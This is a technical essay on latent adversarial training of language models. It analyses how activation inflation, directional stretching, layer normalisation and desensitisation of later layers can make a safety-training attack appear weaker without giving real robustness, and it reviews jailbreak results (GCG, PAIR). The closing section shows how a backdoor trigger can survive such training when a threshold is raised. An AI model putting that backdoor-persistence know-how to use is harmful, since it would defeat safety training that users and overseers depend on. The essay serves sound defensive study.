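*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) shows how firmly an output normalisation limits a layer. It held single neurons in feed-forward layers at fixed values and measured how closely the residual stream aligned with the neuron's direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-2B, both pre-norm models, one neuron could drive this alignment to ±0.99. In Gemma-3-4B, which also normalises the layer's output, none of the four refusal neurons tested drove it past 0.19 at any value up to ±80.

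### Where the perturbation enters

LAT on language models usually adds its perturbation to the residual stream before the next normalisation, where inflation weakens it. An experimenter could instead add it inside the normalisation layer, between the division and the gains. The vector's length there is always √d, where d is its number of entries. For the 4,096 entries common in models of this size, the length is 64. Inflating the stream therefore doesn't weaken the perturbation, and neither does enlarging the gains, because they multiply the signal and the perturbation equally.

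The selective stretch from the previous section still works at that point, but the component along one direction can now grow only if the others shrink. In the example with length 100 and a component of 1 along v, stretching v tenfold and then restoring the length to 100 gives a component of 9.95 along v and shrinks all the other components by half a percent.

If the perturbation is added after the gains are applied, the activations are again easy to enlarge. Training can multiply the gains by c and divide by c the few matrices applied to the result. This is the rescaling from the general proof confined to a single layer, and the rest of the network doesn't have to change.

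*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that activations in Pythia-6.9B have an average length of 11.0 before normalisation and 28.7 after it, including the gains. After the division but before the gains are applied, the length must be 64, because this model's activations also have 4,096 entries. A radius of 2.0 is therefore 18% of the activation's length in the residual stream, 3% after the division and 7% after the gains.

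These positions also differ in which layers the perturbation reaches. A vector added to the residual stream continues to every later layer, while one added inside a normalisation layer directly affects only the layer that reads its output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector at layer 24 did poorly even though it was trained for that position. Placing the vector after layer 25's input normalisation recovered most of the lost performance, so the normalisation step seems to have limited the vector at layer 24.

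### Which parameters training can change

Whether a network can inflate its activations depends mostly on which parameters are trainable. Activations at the attacked point keep their scale if everything before it is frozen, whereas a fully trainable network can inflate the whole residual stream. Most published LAT runs on large models use low-rank adapters and fall between these two cases.

As the previous section showed, low-rank adapters can't enlarge the stream uniformly, but they can stretch a few directions if other adapters compensate wherever the network reads them. The adapters have to learn any such stretch during training, because their correction starts at zero in the standard design, which *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes.

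*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* puts rank-64 adapters on all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in every block. Two of the seven write to the residual stream and five read from it. Ministral-8B has 36 blocks, so an exact stretch along one direction throughout the model would take coordinated changes to 72 writing matrices and 180 reading matrices. Even then, the stretch would be slightly inexact, because the embeddings and the final readout are frozen. But a stretch over a few layers around the attacked one, which later layers roughly cancel, would be enough to lower the training loss.

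The LAT baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* adapts the same matrices except the gate. The input to each gate would therefore be c times too large along a stretched direction, with no adapter there to correct it. This should discourage stretches along directions that the gates depend on, but not along directions that have little effect on them.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) perturb the token embeddings and train adapters on all linear layers. These adapters normally leave the embedding table frozen because it is a lookup table, so training can't change the vectors being attacked. They set the radius as a fraction of the average size of each model's embeddings, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini. If the table is frozen,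 these fractions stay the same throughout training. An adapter on the table itself would let the network stretch the embeddings in as many directions as the adapter's rank allows.

| Set-up | What training changes | Where the adversary acts | Can the whole activation grow? | Can chosen directions grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LAT baseline in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* | Every parameter | Layer 4 or 8 | Yes | Yes |
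| *Trusted Model Environment* | Adapters on all attention and feed-forward matrices | Four depths | Not uniformly | Yes |
| LAT baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders* | The same, without the gate | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Not uniformly | Yes, except at the embeddings, with the gate uncorrected |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Adapters on linear layers | Embeddings | No, if the table is frozen | No, if the table is frozen |
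| Low-rank edit in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training* | One edit at one layer | The same layer or an earlier one | No | No |

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* allows a rough comparison because it trains text classifiers both with every parameter trainable and with the original network frozen and only a small edit trained. For Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-1.4B, the attack is at layer 4 in both versions. With every parameter trainable, the best radii in the paper's sweep were 1.0 for Llama and 0.5 for Pythia. With the original network frozen, it used 0.5 and 0.2. The larger radii under full training are consistent with inflated activations, which would require a larger nominal radius for an attack of the same strength. They are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that a network with every parameter trainable can learn to withstand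 a stronger attack than a small edit can. Measuring activation lengths after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

Freezing the network didn't consistently make it weaker against real attacks. On Pythia-1.4B, adding an optimised suffix to film reviews fooled the fully trained classifier in 14% of cases and the frozen one with its edit in 33%. The frozen classifier was fooled less often than the fully trained one on spam detection (8% against 29%) and on a password-matching task (52% against 88%). The frozen version also used a pruned copy of the model to generate its attacks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of freezing.

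### How long activations are before LAT

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth, because each layer adds to the stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) found roughly exponential growth in every model it tested, though the rate differed even between models in the same family. Over the layers it analysed, *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

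*GEMS* (2026) lists the activation length at each layer of a 32-layer model. The length rises from 2.1 at layer 0 to 8.4 at layer 8, 12.1 at layer 16 and 35.3 at layer 24. In a model with these lengths, the radius of 6.0 from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* would be 72% of the activation's length at layer 8, 50% at layer 16 and 17% at layer 24. These lengths also suggest that freezing the embeddings would only weakly limit inflation in the middle of a network, since most of the length there comes from what earlier layers have added.

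Model families differ even more. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared GPT-J, Pythia and Llama at five layers and found that activations in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times longer than in Llama at the same layer. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found large differences from the first layer onwards, although three generations of OLMo were similar.

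Researchers who steer models have repeatedly run into this problem. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, so it sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) likewise reports strength relative to the typical length at the layer it changes. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a push of 60 in a Qwen model had the same qualitative effects as a push of 2 in a Llama model, once the two were matched as fractions of the activation's length. The Qwen activations had a length of about 430 at layer 10, compared with about 50 in models with 16-bit weights. The paper attributes this difference to storing Qwen's weights in four bits. That would be surprising, since quantised weights are meant to stay close to the originals, and a difference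 between model families could also explain it.

Within one layer of one model, the activation at a prompt's final token has a fairly stable length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured this length on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the later layers, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean for its four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* also found stable lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more variation in Gemma, which it tentatively attributes to Gemma's output normalisation.

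The first token of a text often has a much longer activation than the other tokens. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that it is about 11 times as long at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. The extra length comes from massive activations, a handful of entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They tend to appear abruptly at a particular layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) places this at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 6 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B. An attack at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B therefore comes before they appear, and one at layer 8 comes after.

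*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian et al., 2026) reports the largest single activation in each of 24 models run on the same 5,000 texts. The peaks ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Model size alone doesn't explain this range, since the peak was 2,992 in Gemma-2-2B, 1,656 in Gemma-2-9B and 157,696 in Gemma-2-27B. Gemma 3's output normalisation evidently doesn't keep its activations small, because the learned gains can be large. Number formats don't prevent inflation either. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, can represent numbers up to about 10³⁸ with the same relative precision at every size.

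Massive activations make it harder to say how strong a perturbation is, because they behave mostly like constants. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that replacing them with their average value hardly affects a model, while setting them to zero does serious damage. A perturbation of length 2 can therefore be tiny compared with the whole vector but sizeable compared with the part that varies with the input.

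Fahradyan and colleagues argue that these large entries nevertheless protect a network from perturbations of fixed size. A layer's neurons switch on or off at certain boundaries, and a very large entry can move the activation so far from all of them that a small perturbation crosses none. To test this, they set the largest entries to zero and measured the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, the share fell from 59% to 2% when they zeroed the four largest entries, but only to 57% when they zeroed four at random. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 6.6% to 1.0% with the six largest zeroed, and to 6.1% with six random ones. Zeroing the large entries also cut ordinary accuracy, from 63% to 26% in the GPT model, so some of the lost stability may reflect general damage to the model. Still, the experiment suggests that a layer's resistance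 to a perturbation of fixed size depends on entries that may carry little information about the input.

### One radius in three models

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* attacks Ministral-8B, gemma-2-9b and OLMo-2-7B to stop them from leaking private data. It uses a radius of 2.0 at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of each model's depth, which in OLMo-2-7B means layers 6, 14, 22 and 29. The strength of the attacks depends on the activation lengths at those layers, which have to be estimated from measurements of these and similar models. The table assumes that the radius limits the perturbation of each token separately.

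| Model and place | Length of the activation | A radius of 2.0 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-layer model in *GEMS*, layer 6 | 7.0 | 29% |
| The same model, layer 22 | 27.5 | 7.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, average | 11.0 | 18% |
| Qwen model in *Rule vs.Consequence*, layer 10 | about 430 | 0.5% |
| gemma-2-9b, token with the largest entry | at least 1,656 | at most 0.12% |

The last row concerns an extreme token, but the data from Chen, Tian and colleagues also give a lower bound on the length of the rest of that token's activation. The median magnitude of its 3,584 entries is 1.5, so at least half of them have a magnitude of 1.5 or more, and together those have a length of at least 63. A radius of 2.0 is at most about 3% of that length. These figures are for the base model, and the instruction-tuned model used in the LAT runs may differ.

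The lengths of function vectors are another clue. Researchers extract these vectors from a model's activations and add them back to make the model perform a particular task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports average lengths of 277 to 283 in Gemma-2 models with the same width and depth as gemma-2-9b, and 9.7 to 12.6 in Mistral models. A perturbation of length 2.0 would be 0.7% of the typical length in Gemma and 16% to 21% in Mistral. These figures are only a proxy, because function vectors aren't whole activations and Mistral-7B is a different model from Ministral-8B.

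Less information is available for OLMo-2-7B. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) gives its width as 4,096, but width alone doesn't determine how long the activations are.

The shared radius therefore probably makes the attack much weaker on Gemma than on Ministral. Within each model, the attack is probably also weaker near the end than near the beginning, at least relative to the stream. Differences in robustness among the three models after training may reflect these differences in attack strength as much as the models themselves. The leak rates measured under adversarial prompts are still valid for each trained model, since those prompts are real inputs.

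The search may not reach the edge of its ball. It takes eight steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If it starts from zero and uses an optimiser like Adam, which moves each entry by about the learning rate at each step, each entry moves by at most about 0.008 in total. For 4,096 entries, that gives a perturbation of length 0.008 × 64, or about 0.5, which is a quarter of the permitted radius. With plain gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradient. If the search does stop that early, its step size limits the attack much more than ε does.

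Training could in principle weaken the attack further by inflating the activations, but this is much harder in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. The adapters leave the gains of those normalisation layers frozen, which caps the total length of each output, though the layers can still redistribute that length among directions. The residual stream can grow only within those caps, for example if successive outputs line up more closely, which would change what the model computes. Ministral-8B has no such cap, so its adapters can make outputs longer along the directions they control. Average lengths measured before training are therefore a better guide to the trained Gemma and OLMo models than to the trained Ministral, but they don't rule out stretching along a few directions in any of the three.

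## Whether training pushes activations to grow

Rescaling a network can lower its LAT loss, but gradient descent won't necessarily find the rescaled version. It changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest locally. Those steps can also change what the network computes, which may make it more robust to real inputs. Many LAT runs on language models stop after tens or hundreds of steps, so how fast the activations grow matters as much as whether they grow.

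### The attack as a penalty on the gradient

Close to an activation h, the loss is almost a straight slope. The gradient ∇ₕL points in the steepest uphill direction, and its length is the rise in loss per unit of distance. An adversary with a small radius does best by going straight uphill as far as it can, so

LAT loss ≈ L(g(h), y) + ε‖∇ₕL‖.

LAT therefore acts roughly like ordinary training with an added penalty on the length of the gradient. In *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, Park and Lee (2021) derive this penalty for image classifiers under any way of measuring the perturbation. When the attack covers several layers, each layer contributes its own term.

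After a rescaling by c, the slope is c times gentler:

LAT loss ≈ L(g(h), y) + (ε/c)‖∇ₕL‖.

Growing the activations by 1% leaves the first term, the clean loss, unchanged and lowers the second term, the penalty, by about 1%. Growth therefore lowers the training loss wherever the penalty is above zero. The same holds for a targeted adversary. It moves along the gradient of a different loss, the one for the harmful answer, but its effect on the training loss still falls by a factor of c.

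In the two-number network, let the loss be log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the refusal score, 1.4. The clean loss is 0.22 and the gradient has length 0.20, so with ε = 1 the formula predicts a LAT loss of 0.42. The exact value is 0.51, because the slope steepens as the score falls. After a tenfold rescaling, the exact LAT loss drops to 0.241. The formula gives 0.240, which is closer because the adversary can now reach a much smaller part of the original space.

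Park and Lee regard the penalty as a benefit because smaller gradients keep the loss closer to linear, which makes one-step attacks more reliable for training. But rescaling the activations also shrinks the gradients with respect to them, and it leaves the gradient with respect to the input unchanged, since f now amplifies every input change by c. Park and Lee's method can also attack the input. The network can't rescale its input, so it can lower that part of the penalty only by changing the function it computes.

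### How fast the imbalance grows

The one-dimensional network with f(x) = ax and g(h) = bh is simple enough to follow through training. At x = 1, the output ab is also the margin, and the adversary can lower it to m = b(a − ε). Let ℓ′ be the rate at which the loss falls as m grows, written as a positive number. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

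da/dt = ℓ′b and db/dt = ℓ′(a − ε).

The difference a² − b² measures how unevenly the two parts share the work. Its rate of change is

2a·ℓ′b − 2b·ℓ′(a − ε) = 2ℓ′bε.

Without an attack, ε is zero and the difference stays constant, so clean training never increases a while decreasing b. Training with an attack always increases the difference, so it pushes activations to grow, at least in this network.

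The push toward larger activations also weakens as the margin m under attack grows. For the loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), |ℓ′| is 0.5 at m = 0, 0.047 at m = 3 and 0.0025 at m = 6, so once the network withstands the attack comfortably, larger activations barely reduce the loss.

The amount of inflation depends on whether the product ab can change. Suppose it is free to change, and training starts at a = b = 2 with ε = 0.5. The rates above keep (a − ε)² − b² constant, so when a has reached 10, b has reached 9.6. Training has mostly enlarged both weights, which raises the output everywhere, and a stays within ε of b however long training continues. At the start, only 2% of the fall in loss comes from the pure rescaling direction, in which a grows and b shrinks by the same factor.

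Now suppose that other training data hold ab at 4. A loss that depends only on the clean output depends on a and b only through their product, so training on it leaves a² − b² unchanged. The attack still raises this difference at the rate 2ℓ′bε, and because the product is fixed, a must grow while b shrinks. The rate falls as b shrinks, so for large a, a grows only as the cube root of training time. Increasing a from 2 to 20 takes over a hundred times as long as increasing it from 2 to 4.

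So inflation should matter most after the network's computation has settled but before the loss under attack has become small. These rates assume plain gradient descent. Language-model runs generally use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. A small gradient that always points the same way can then move a weight almost as fast as a large one, provided no larger gradient acts on the same weight. The slowdown may therefore be much milder in practice.

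### What weight decay allows

Weight decay makes the best scale finite, and the penalty formula gives its size. Let P and Q again be the squared norms of the weights that write and read the activation. With decay strength λ, the part of the training objective that depends on c is approximately

(ε/c)‖∇ₕL‖ + (λ/2)(c²P + Q/c²).

Take P = Q, so that the weights start out balanced, and let R be the attack penalty divided by the weight penalty, both at c = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

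c⁴ − 1 = Rc.

If the two penalties are equal, the best scale is c = 1.22. If the attack penalty is ten times as large, it is 2.19, and if it is a thousand times as large, it is about 10. For large R, the best scale is roughly the cube root of R. It falls towards 1 as the loss saturates and the gradient shrinks, so a long enough run with weight decay would undo the excess inflation.

*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) deliberately uses a similar balance. Its training penalizes large weights, but a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking those weights and enlarging a later readout. The experimenters therefore add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the hidden states, so that a signal shrunk to the noise level is lost. According to the paper, the noise has this effect only if the network can't first amplify its signals without penalty. Because the penalty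 favors smaller weights and the fixed noise limits how far they can shrink, the weights settle at a scale set by the noise.

LAT runs are probably too short to reach such a balance. AdamW applies weight decay by shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each update. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0002, the total shrinkage over 780 updates is about 0.16%. When only low-rank adapters are trainable, decay shrinks the adapters towards zero, which resists any departure from the base model, including a change of scale. At these settings, that effect is just as weak.

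### Short runs and loss cut-offs

AdamW moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, so the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far a parameter can travel. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* trains for 120 updates, in 60 steps of two. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, attack the token embeddings and train for 60 updates. Xhonneux and colleagues train for 780 updates with their main method and 360 with a variant called CAPO.

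| Run | Updates | Learning rate | Updates × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trusted Model Environment* | 120 | 0.00005 | 0.006 |
| Fu and Wang | 60 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | 360 | 0.0002 | 0.07 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, main method | 780 | 0.0002 | 0.16 |

Xhonneux and colleagues lower the learning rate over the run, so their true limits are about half of these. A typical weight in a matrix with 4,096 inputs is around 0.016, so even the smallest total is not negligible. But these totals don't translate directly into changes in the weights, because a parameter moves the full distance only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout, and because an adapter's correction is the product of two small matrices. Short runs make uniform tenfold growth in the activations unlikely, but they don't rule out moderate growth along a few directions.

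Many recipes also stop rewarding the model once it does well enough. Xhonneux and colleagues divide the adversarial loss into a "toward" term, which raises the probability of the safe answer, and an "away" term, which lowers the probability of the harmful one. In early experiments the away term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs of 0.5 for the toward term and usually −5 for the away term. When a term falls below its cut-off, its gradient is meant to shrink to a thousandth of its size. (The printed formula reverses the inequality, which would weaken terms that are still too high, but the text describes clamping low values.) *Trusted Model Environment* drops a token from its away term once the token's log-probability is below −5, a probability of about 0.7%.

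A cut-off limits how much training rewards inflation, but it doesn't favour real robustness over inflation. Training stops encouraging both once either has lowered the attacked loss to the threshold, and a small change may be enough. In the two-number network with ε = 2, the attacked loss is 1.04. Enlarging the activations by a factor of 2.1 lowers it to 0.5. With a cut-off of 1.0, the value Fu and Wang use for the toward term, enlarging them by 3% is enough. In both cases, the jailbreak that moves the original activation by 2.8 still succeeds.

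### Penalties that compare outputs

LAT recipes often include a term that keeps the trained model close to the original on harmless prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues do this for Llama-3-8B with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They found that this generally worked better than the method they had used for Llama-2, which was to mix in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations.

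The KL penalty compares only unperturbed outputs, so an exact rescaling leaves it unchanged for every c. Its slope in the rescaling direction is therefore zero, however strong the penalty is.

A real transformer with adapters can usually rescale its activations only approximately, which changes the outputs a little. The KL penalty is at its minimum when training begins, so a small change in the outputs raises it in proportion to the square of that change, while the attacked loss falls in proportion to the stretch. A small stretch can therefore lower the total loss even when it is inexact.

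CAPO uses the original model to limit inflation more effectively. It measures how strongly the model under attack prefers the safe answer to the harmful one, in log-probability, and subtracts the original model's preference without an attack. It trains this difference towards 1/(2β), which is 2 at the paper's usual β = 0.25. Rescaling the original model can at best cancel the attack, which raises the difference to 0. To reach 2, the model has to change its unattacked outputs. Inflation can still help after that if the parameters that set the scale are trainable.

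The results of Sheshadri and colleagues confirm that training with a KL penalty does more than rescale activations. On Llama-3-8B, adding embedding and latent attacks to refusal training reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, from 14.3% to 3.3%. The success rate of GCG, which searches for a suffix of tokens that gets the model to comply, fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. An exact rescaling can't explain these reductions, because it doesn't affect attacks on real prompts. It is still unknown how much of the fall in training loss came from activations growing.

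### Fu and Wang's theorem

Fu and Wang study why perturbing embeddings should protect a model from jailbreaks made of ordinary tokens. Their theory concerns a simplified transformer, with one attention layer and no nonlinearity, that solves regression problems given in its prompt. Each prompt contains N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for a hidden vector w that differs from prompt to prompt. The model must predict y for a new input x_q. A trainable matrix W turns each x into an embedding Wx.

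During training, the adversary adds a vector of length at most ε to each embedded example, but leaves the labels and the query alone. At test time it works on the raw inputs and may move each of the last M examples by up to ρ, much as a jailbreak suffix alters the end of a prompt. The worst-case training loss is hard to handle exactly, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it. They obtain the predictor

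ŷ = (1/N) Y Xᵀ Wᵀ (W Γ Λ Wᵀ + Tr(Λ) ε² I)⁻¹ W Λ x_q.

Here X and Y hold the examples and their labels, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, Tr(Λ) is the sum of their variances, and Γ is ((N + 1)/N)Λ + (Tr(Λ)/N)I. The term with ε² enlarges the matrix being inverted, which shrinks the prediction towards zero, as ridge regression does, and makes it less sensitive to altered examples.

They then bound the risk, meaning half the expected squared error under the test-time attack. Up to constant factors, it is at most

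(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant,

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W and σ_min is the smallest. The bound falls as ε grows, which is their explanation of why attacks on embeddings protect against attacks on inputs. It is a loose bound. The constant in the proof is Tr(Λ), while a model that answers zero to every question has a risk of only Tr(Λ)/2. The theorem therefore can't show that the trained model does better than this trivial one, though the predictor does show what ε does.

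Both formulas depend on the scale of W. The next step is not in the paper but follows directly from its formulas. Replace W with sW. The part of the predictor that contains W becomes

s²Wᵀ (s² W Γ Λ Wᵀ + Tr(Λ) ε² I)⁻¹ W = Wᵀ (W Γ Λ Wᵀ + Tr(Λ)(ε/s)² I)⁻¹ W.

This is the original expression with ε² replaced by (ε/s)². In the bound, ε⁴ becomes (ε/s)⁴. The effective radius is therefore ε/s, as in the general proof. A model trained at ε = 1 with embeddings ten times as long makes the same predictions as one trained at ε = 0.1 with the original embeddings.

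Training also favours a larger W in this model. Fu and Wang's proof gathers the loss into a square that the other parameters can reduce to zero, and treats what remains as constant. But one of the remaining terms contains W, which is trainable. With a single input of variance 1 and a very large number of examples, working out that term gives a lowest achievable loss of

2ε²/(W² + ε²),

and the predictor multiplies the ordinary regression answer by W²/(W² + ε²). At ε = 1 and W = 1, the loss is 1 and the multiplier is 0.5. At W = 10, the loss is 0.02 and the multiplier is 0.99. The training loss has fallen by a factor of 50, while an altered example now moves the prediction about twice as far as before. Inflation in this model actively removes the protection, because the other weights adapt to an attack that has become weaker.

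### The regulariser on six models

Fu and Wang's bound is smallest when the singular values of W are neither very large nor very small, so they add a penalty, β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², on how far the singular values lie from their mean σ̄. This can discourage inflation, because multiplying W by s multiplies the penalty by s², and stretching a single direction usually increases it too. But if all the singular values are equal, the penalty is zero whatever their size, so it doesn't fix the scale against which ε is measured.

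They tested the method on six language models with a radius of 0.05. In the table, utility is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model, corrected for length. The other columns give the success rates of two of the six attacks, averaged over five attempts per prompt. All figures are percentages, and each arrow points from the plain method's result to the regularised method's.

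| Model | Utility before training | Utility after training | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 → 65.1 | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 → 29.1 | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 → 65.8 | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 → 29.7 | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 → 74.1 | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 |
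| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 → 40.4 | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 |

The evidence is mixed on Fu and Wang's conclusion that the regulariser gives a better tradeoff between robustness and utility. On Vicuna and Mistral, utility rose but both attacks succeeded more often, and the reverse happened on the other four models. Some of these tradeoffs look favourable. Vicuna gained 28 points of utility, and attacks on Llama-2 succeeded much less often while its utility fell by under 2 points. But Llama-3.1 lost 16 points of utility while the success rate of each of the two attacks fell by only about 1 point, and a third attack, BEAST, succeeded more often (9.0%, up from 4.4%).

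These results provide little evidence about inflation. The regularised runs also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the plain runs, and this difference alone could move a model along the tradeoff. Varying β from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen produced no clear trend, which Fu and Wang attribute to AdamW's rescaling of gradients. A run with the lower weight and no regulariser would show which change mattered. Even an improvement due to the regulariser alone would not show that the plain method had been enlarging the embeddings, because the regulariser acts on the spread of the singular values.

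Another of Fu and Wang's experiments gives some evidence against strong inflation, at least over 60 updates. The embedding table has its own adapter in these runs, so training can enlarge the embeddings being attacked. When they varied ε between 0 and 0.1 on Vicuna, the plain method's utility fell rapidly as the radius grew. If the embeddings had grown in proportion to ε, the effective radius would have stayed about the same, and utility should have changed much less.

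### Measured growth

No study appears to have published the length of a language model's activations before and after LAT. Fu and Wang come closest by tracking the singular values of the embedding matrix during training. The regulariser lowered the largest value and raised the smallest, while the mean differed from the plain method's by less than 2% on every model. This comparison doesn't show how far either method moved the mean from its starting point. A few singular values could also grow a lot without changing the mean much. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, nine of average size could each grow tenfold and raise the mean by only 2%.

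Borras and colleagues still provide the clearest measurements of growth. Their noise-trained classifiers developed much larger weights with batch normalisation but not without it. Networks of rectifiers can also be rescaled without normalisation, but training didn't produce this rescaling, perhaps because it requires two layers to change together.

Pre-norm transformers fall between these cases, because each layer normalises its input, but later layers still have to produce larger outputs. Borras and colleagues also trained their networks to convergence, which gave the weights far more time to grow than a typical LAT run does.

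*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports a related effect in networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. The paper adds noise just before a tanh function, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The function is almost flat far from zero, so noise there hardly changes the output. Neurons trained with noise sat almost entirely at the two extremes, whereas those trained without it used the whole range. Regularisation pulled the neurons back towards zero, opposing the effect of the noise much as weight decay opposes the attack penalty in the calculation above.

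Measuring whether LAT inflates activations requires a comparison run with the same data, the same number of updates and ε set to zero, because activations can also grow without an adversary. *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that activations in an image-generating network grew throughout ordinary training and showed no sign of levelling off, even though each block contained normalisation layers. The paper attributes this to long residual paths without normalisation, which transformers also have. When the researchers redesigned the layers so that they could no longer change the overall size of the activations, the growth disappeared and the images improved.

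## Later layers that stop responding in the attacked subspace

The attack penalty ε‖∇ₕL‖ shrinks when activations grow, but it also shrinks when the later part g of the network responds less to them. In the second case, the activations can stay the same size, so comparing their norms before and after training would not reveal the change.

The sensitivity of g along a direction v of length 1 is the size of the change in its output per unit of movement of h along v. For a small movement t, that is

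‖g(h + tv) − g(h)‖ / t.

In the two-number network, the refusal score is 0.8 times the first entry minus 0.6 times the second. Its sensitivity is 0.8 along the first axis, 0.6 along the second and 0 along (0.6, 0.8). Sensitivity is highest, at 1, along the adversary's best direction, (−0.8, 0.6).

Suppose training leaves f unchanged but changes g, so that the score becomes 0.224 times the first entry plus 0.168 times the second. The training activation (4, 3) still scores 1.4, but the highest sensitivity has fallen from 1 to 0.28. An adversary with ε = 2 can now lower the score only to 0.84, so the model refuses. The jailbreak that moves the activation by 2.8 used to lower the score to −1.4. Now it lowers the score only to 1.18 and the model refuses, so the improvement is real. However, the model now also refuses a harmless request it used to answer, with activation (1, 3), because its score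 has risen from −1.0 to 0.73.

Desensitisation means that later layers respond less to changes in the attacked subspace, the directions in which the training adversary finds harmful perturbations. Its effect on behaviour with real inputs depends on which inputs produce activations along those directions and on what else changes in the network. A network can also resist the attack by moving the harmful behaviour to other directions or by raising the activation level needed to trigger it.

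| Change in the network | Effect on the training attack | Effect on real inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower sensitivity along v, with earlier layers writing more strongly along v | Weakens it | None |
| Lower sensitivity along a direction that real inputs use | Weakens it | Changes the outputs, for better or worse |
| Lower sensitivity along a direction that no real input uses | Weakens it | None |
| The behaviour moves to another direction, layer or token position | Weakens it if the attack doesn't reach the new place | The behaviour survives |
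| The behaviour starts at a higher threshold | Defeats it if the threshold is out of reach | Strong triggers still work, weak ones fail |

When earlier layers compensate by writing more strongly, the result is the stretch along one direction from the general proof.

### A threshold just out of reach

Suppose a model produces a harmful output whenever the activation's component along v exceeds 3. Ordinary training prompts give a component of 0, and a backdoor trigger sets it to 10. With ε = 6, the adversary can raise the component from 0 to 6 and produce the harmful output, which LAT penalises. Training can remove this penalty by raising the threshold to 7. Attacks of length 6 on the training prompts then no longer produce the harmful output, so the attacked loss is as low as if the behaviour were gone. The backdoor trigger still produces the harmful output because it sets the component to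 10, which is above the new threshold.

The activations have not been rescaled, and the effective radius is still 6. Measuring sensitivity at the training activations doesn't reveal the change either, because g is flat around a component of 0 both before and after. The guarantee still holds as stated, because it covers only inputs that move the activation by 6 or less, and the trigger moves it by 10.

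Unlike stretching the activations, raising the threshold still helps somewhat. The table also includes a weaker trigger, perhaps a garbled version of the real one, that originally sets the component to 5.

| Network | Threshold | Component under the full trigger | Attack with ε = 6 | Full trigger | Weaker trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 10 | Succeeds | Works | Works |
| Stretched by 2.5 along v | 7.5 | 25 | Fails | Works | Works |
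| Threshold raised to 7 | 7 | 10 | Fails | Works | Fails |
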